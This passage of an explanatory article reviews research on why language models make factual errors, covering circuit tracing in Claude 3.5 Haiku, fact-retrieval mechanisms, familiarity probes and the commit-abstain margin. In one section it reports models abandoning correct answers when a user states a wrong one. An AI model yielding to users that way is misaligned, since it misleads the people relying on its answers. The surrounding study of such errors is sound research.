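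The assumption about the prompt is strong, because a user who names Jerry should shift the odds towards him. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) suggests why this may not happen. When two facts share much of their wording, a model can overlook the words that distinguish the less common one. In the Seinfeld case, it would overlook "Jerry". This would also fit Opus 4.8's failure to notice the planted mistake.

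Fame alone doesn't explain the errors about scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on the link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award. They didn't measure how often such links appear in training text, so this part of their theory remains untested.

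Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, also found mixed evidence about fame. They used Wikipedia to estimate popularity and tested older models on films, songs and basketball players. GPT-3.5's typical wrong answer for a player's birthplace was a much better-known city than the right one, but its typical wrong answer for a film's director was less well known than the right one. For films and songs, though, the models were more confident in a wrong name if it often appeared in the same articles as the title.

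Thinking helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek far more on the scientist questions than it helped Opus 4.8 with Seinfeld. This may be because the scientist questions name both candidates, so a model can recall facts about each and compare them. With Seinfeld, longer reasoning may just add detail to the false scene.

The largest test of true and false premises suggests that models rarely contradict users who are right. Seo and colleagues gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion. Every model was most accurate when the user stated the right answer. On average across topics, models abandoned 4.5% of their correct answers when the user was right and 19.5% when the user was wrong. For arts and entertainment, the rate when the user was right was slightly lower, at 3.6%, so models weren't especially likely to contradict correct users about fiction.

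But an average of 4.5% could still include a few facts with much higher rates. Seo and colleagues also told the models to answer in a word or phrase without reasoning, so the models had little chance to reconstruct a whole scene. A closer test of the Seinfeld result would use the same three framings on hundreds of plot details, allow full replies and include models from several developers.

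## How a model recalls a fact and judges whether it knows it

The Seinfeld study and similar tests measure only a model's answers. Researchers can also record a model's internal activity as it answers a question, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes. This helps them tell whether the model doesn't recognise the subject or recognises it but has no answer to the question.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called its representation. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one idea, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name.

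### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for its MLP layers, with 30 million features, and used it to graph how features strengthened or weakened each other before the model produced the next token. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested their explanations by making features more or less active in Haiku itself.

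For example, Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped activate features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

They used the same method to study how Haiku handles names it doesn't know. Without the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Sentences like this usually end with a sport, so a model trained to predict text will guess one. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

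In the chat, features related to sports still made the name of a sport more likely, but what Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and led to the apology. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, because features that respond to any chat between a user and the assistant strengthen them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. In its summary, Anthropic describes declining to speculate as Claude's default behavior and says that something has to inhibit this default before Claude answers.

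Michael Jordan's name provides that inhibition. It activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

If this account is right, raising the "known answer" features should cause a false answer even when the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers tried this on the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. The change removed the obstacle to answering without adding any information about Batkin. When the researchers lowered the same features on the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

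### A familiar name and a wrong paper

Haiku also made this kind of error without interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less well known and helped to run the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

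| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Active | Weak or inactive | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Too weak to block an apology | Active | An apology |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | An apology |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Too weak to cause an apology | Someone else's paper |

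Karpathy's name activated several of the same features as Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, Haiku declined to name a paper. When they strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batson, Haiku invented an answer.

The name alone therefore seems to have stopped Haiku from apologising, whether or not it could recall a paper. Relying on name recognition usually works well, since a model that recognises a person can often answer questions about them. When it fails, the model's other knowledge makes the error more convincing. Karpathy works on deep learning, so a famous paper on deep learning was a plausible guess.

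The evidence comes from a few prompts that Lindsey and colleagues chose because the method worked on them. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects. In one test, raising the "unknown name" features failed to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Newer models may work differently.

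### How a model retrieves the fact

Recognising a name doesn't supply the answer. The standard account of how a model finds one comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 on models that are now very old. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, in three runs per fact:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activity as it predicted "Seattle".
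2. They added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the original activity at one token in one layer. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that location carried information needed for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLP layers.

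Meng and colleagues then edited a single MLP layer to change facts in the model, for example so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris. On a test of 10,000 facts, their edits produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer produced it 99.6% of the time, so this success rate is weak evidence about where the model originally stored a fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how the information reaches the answer. They tested GPT-2 and the six-billion-weight GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the process has three steps:

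1. **Information gathers at the name.** Early MLP layers add facts and associations about Beats Music to the representation of the last token in its name.
2. **The requested relation moves to the end.** Attention carries "is owned by" to the last token of the prompt, where the model will predict the next word.
3. **Later layers extract the answer.** Attention heads use the relation to pull the matching attribute, "Apple", from the representation of the name.

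To check the first step, the researchers converted the representation of the name into the 50 words it most strongly favored. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel" and "Stark". In later layers, close to half of the words were related to the subject, judging by paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. To check the other steps, they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to other parts of it. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. They observed attention heads extracting the answer in about 70% of predictions.

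Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes mechanisms that could also produce wrong ones. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject and extract facts about it that may be irrelevant to the question. Others respond mainly to the relation and promote many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one. For "plays the sport of", these heads could promote sports even if the model knew nothing about the person. This would fit Haiku's answer of "Pickleball", although nobody has tested that explanation.

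The layers that matter most for recalling a fact differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that these are early MLP layers in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1-8B, but early attention layers in Llama 3.2-3B and most Qwen models. A correct explanation of where GPT-2 recalls a fact may therefore be wrong for a newer model.

### Features for known and unknown names

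The Haiku study built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the names in between.

Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, the main "unknown" feature responded to slightly altered famous names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film title "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often on these, and the "known" features less often.

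Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model greatly reduced refusals, and raising the "known" feature reduced them slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

The researchers found these features in the version of Gemma without chat training, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining therefore probably produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and fine-tuning connected it to "I don't know". Raising the "unknown" feature also made later attention heads attend less to the name, which would make it harder for them to extract facts about it.

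Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found similar signals in 12 newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The main dataset has 1,200 Polish people and places, ranked by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. In all four model families, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) could tell real names from invented ones before the model began its answer.

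Without special instructions, only Gemma-4-12B declined questions. Adding or subtracting one direction in its internal activity raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to 0%. This is good evidence that a familiarity signal still controls refusals in at least one 2026 model.

Qwen3-14B also had internal activity that distinguished real names from invented ones, but it answered anyway. Even for the most-viewed tenth of the real names, only 16% of its answers were correct. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split between models in a test of name recognition. Some models often declined to describe little-known people, while others always produced a confident biography.

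Familiarity also comes in degrees. In Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, the probe's score rose with the number of page views, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with only 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation in Llama 3.1-8B from 0.19 to 0.36, so the signal partly reflects how much text about a subject the model was trained on.

### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

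A wrong answer about a familiar subject may still come from ignorance. To separate ignorance from errors on facts the model knows, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, first asked each question six times in a neutral prompt. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none were, and set aside the rest.

They then asked about the known facts again using four other kinds of prompt. The models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the questions came from the standard sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

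| Prompt | Wrong answers about known facts |
|---|---|
| Asks for factual and precise answers | 4–12% |
| Asks for help in the voice of an invented person | 4–13% |
| Tells a story with typos about two students taking a test | 4–14% |
| Starts with three wrong answers to other questions | 11–24% |

Even a prompt that asked for accuracy caused some errors. Given the neutral prompt, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when told to be factual and precise, it named the Arctic fox. However, the neutral prompt included three worked examples and the other prompts usually had only one, so some errors may come from having fewer examples.

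The distinction matters for fixing errors. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text", it corrected 9–51% of errors about known facts but only 1–3% of those about unknown facts.

Their follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), examined how certain models were when they made errors about facts they knew. It measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, the study set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that threshold.

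Mistral's chat version was more overconfident than the original version, which had no chat training. About 20% of the chat version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9, while the same share of the original's errors had a probability of at least about 0.5. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma-2-9B, and sometimes slightly more so.

Some facts seem especially likely to cause confident errors. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that a model made under two different prompts. For Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, the two sets overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

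An app that hides uncertain answers would miss many wrong ones. Of the methods the researchers tried, checking whether repeated answers disagree missed the most. Asking twice, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA, has the same weakness.

The rates of 4–24% in the first study may be somewhat too high. In the follow-up, the researchers removed 10–45% of the apparent errors because some were correct answers worded differently. They deliberately used a strict filter, so it probably removed some real errors too.

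### Right answers that a model almost never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models contain more knowledge than their answers reveal. The researchers asked three models with seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and also took its single most likely answer. If the right answer never appeared, they added it to the list.

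Researchers measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. For example, two right answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and ten wrong ones make 20 pairs. If the method ranks the right answer higher in 15 of them, the model's knowledge of that fact is 0.75.

External methods used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would judge a proposed answer "True". The internal method was a probe that read the model's activity while it processed the question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

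The probe revealed more knowledge than any external method in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never given it in 1,000 tries. This could sometimes happen by luck. With three different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right answer first a quarter of the time, but with 100, only about 1% of the time.

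A correct answer that never appears in 1,000 tries is almost out of reach for reinforcement learning. Its chance of appearing on each try is probably below 0.3%, since an answer with that chance would appear at least once in 1,000 tries about 95% of the time. Even at 0.3%, only about 2.4% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain the correct answer.

Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% over the model's most likely answer. Gekhman and colleagues calculate that a further 40% improvement would be possible if the right answers were always among the samples. (Both percentages are relative to the model's original accuracy.)

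A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results don't show that the model "knew" it was giving a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues offer another explanation, that a different prompt might bring out the same facts. Their tests of much larger models support this. The models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order of the original text, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), than with questions that followed it. That disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, where the models could recognise answers they had trouble producing.

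### Why a stated fact may never have been checked

Recognising a subject, retrieving a fact about it and checking the answer can each succeed when another fails. Haiku recognised Karpathy's name but gave a wrong paper. Gekhman and colleagues' models could contain a signal favouring the right answer yet never produce that answer. A model can also use a fact in one conversation and dispute it in another, as Opus 4.8 did with a fact about the Empress of Ireland.

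In the Haiku examples, before the model had written a title, the familiarity of the name helped determine whether it would answer. That is a judgement about the person named, and nothing in the traced mechanism compares the finished title with Karpathy's actual papers. Haiku may make such a comparison somewhere that the tracing missed, but a confident answer does not prove that it did.

The same mechanism could explain why Opus 4.8 rarely searched before answering about Seinfeld, though nobody has traced the model on this question. It surely recognises the show and its characters, which could suppress doubt even if it can't recall who took the polygraph.

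A model can check its answer while thinking, but it may not. Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning models cites studies in which probes on certain layers could detect whether an answer was correct. It also cites a study in which models that reflected on an answer mostly confirmed it and rarely changed it. "Let me check" in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a useful check. RL can make stored facts easier to retrieve, but that doesn't mean the model checks them.

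### Doubt that does not reach the answer

On a more optimistic reading, models already have usable signals of doubt, but training has failed to connect them to what the models write. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Some of the questions were answerable, and the rest either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

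Before a model wrote anything, Nguyen and colleagues compared two scores. One belonged to the most likely token that would begin an answer, and the other to the most likely token that would begin an admission such as "don't know". They call the difference the commit-abstain margin:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. The scores are logarithmic, so the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

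When an answerable and an unanswerable question are picked at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models do distinguish between the two kinds to some extent. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's attention heads and MLP layers, typically about 5%. The parts that favored answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Even amplifying the abstaining parts by a factor of 1,000 hardly reduced how often the models answered unanswerable questions.

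A small classifier that read the activity of all these parts improved the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 percentage points over the model's own margin. It also reduced mistaken abstentions by a factor of 2.5, so the improvement didn't come just from refusing more often. Similar classifiers worked on larger models, with 27 to 35 billion weights.

This seems to conflict with the Haiku study, in which declining is the default. But the studies used different models, questions and methods, and in both, signals that favor answering can override signals of doubt. Nguyen and colleagues' questions also differ from those that lead to many simple factual errors. A model may detect a missing document or an unknowable future more easily than a false birthday, which has the same form as a true one.

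Training can probably make a model's answers reflect its uncertainty, since Gemma's chat training seems to have done this for unfamiliar names. Rewarding the model for abstaining may strengthen this effect.

### Whether a probe works on new kinds of fact

A probe may learn only how the model represents typical right answers to one kind of question, rather than detecting truth in general. A probe trained on questions about authors, for example, might be little use for festival dates. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author), so their results can't rule this out.

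A probe may also detect familiarity instead of truth. In Brzezinka's earlier work, a signal that separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly was much worse at predicting whether an answer would be correct. In the 2026 study, methods that used the finished answer predicted errors better on average than methods that used only the question. Ferrando and colleagues, however, found a feature in an older Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, it was more active before the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The feature is useful evidence of doubt but far too unreliable to serve as a fact-checker.

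The evidence is mixed on whether these classifiers work beyond their training data. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier still worked on sets of questions it hadn't seen in training. In Brzezinka's study, a probe trained on questions in one language and tested on new names in the other kept 98–100% of its usual score for the Bielik models, but only 74–93% for Gemma 4. These experiments tested whether a classifier could tell if a question was answerable or a name was familiar, so success doesn't show that a probe can recognise a true date.

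Simhi and colleagues tested errors about known facts more directly in 2024. A probe trained on a model's own errors in one kind of prompt was, on average, about five percentage points less accurate on another kind. Probes trained on standard lists of right and wrong answers did worse than those trained on the model's own errors. Models also differed in which known facts they got wrong. Of the facts that at least one of two models got wrong, both got only 10–36% wrong. A probe built for one model may therefore be of little use for another.

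A better test would be to train a probe on one kind of fact, such as who wrote a book, and then try it on birthdays, festival dates and plot details. The test would include facts that the model had learned but got wrong with high confidence, since those errors are the hardest to detect from the model's uncertainty.
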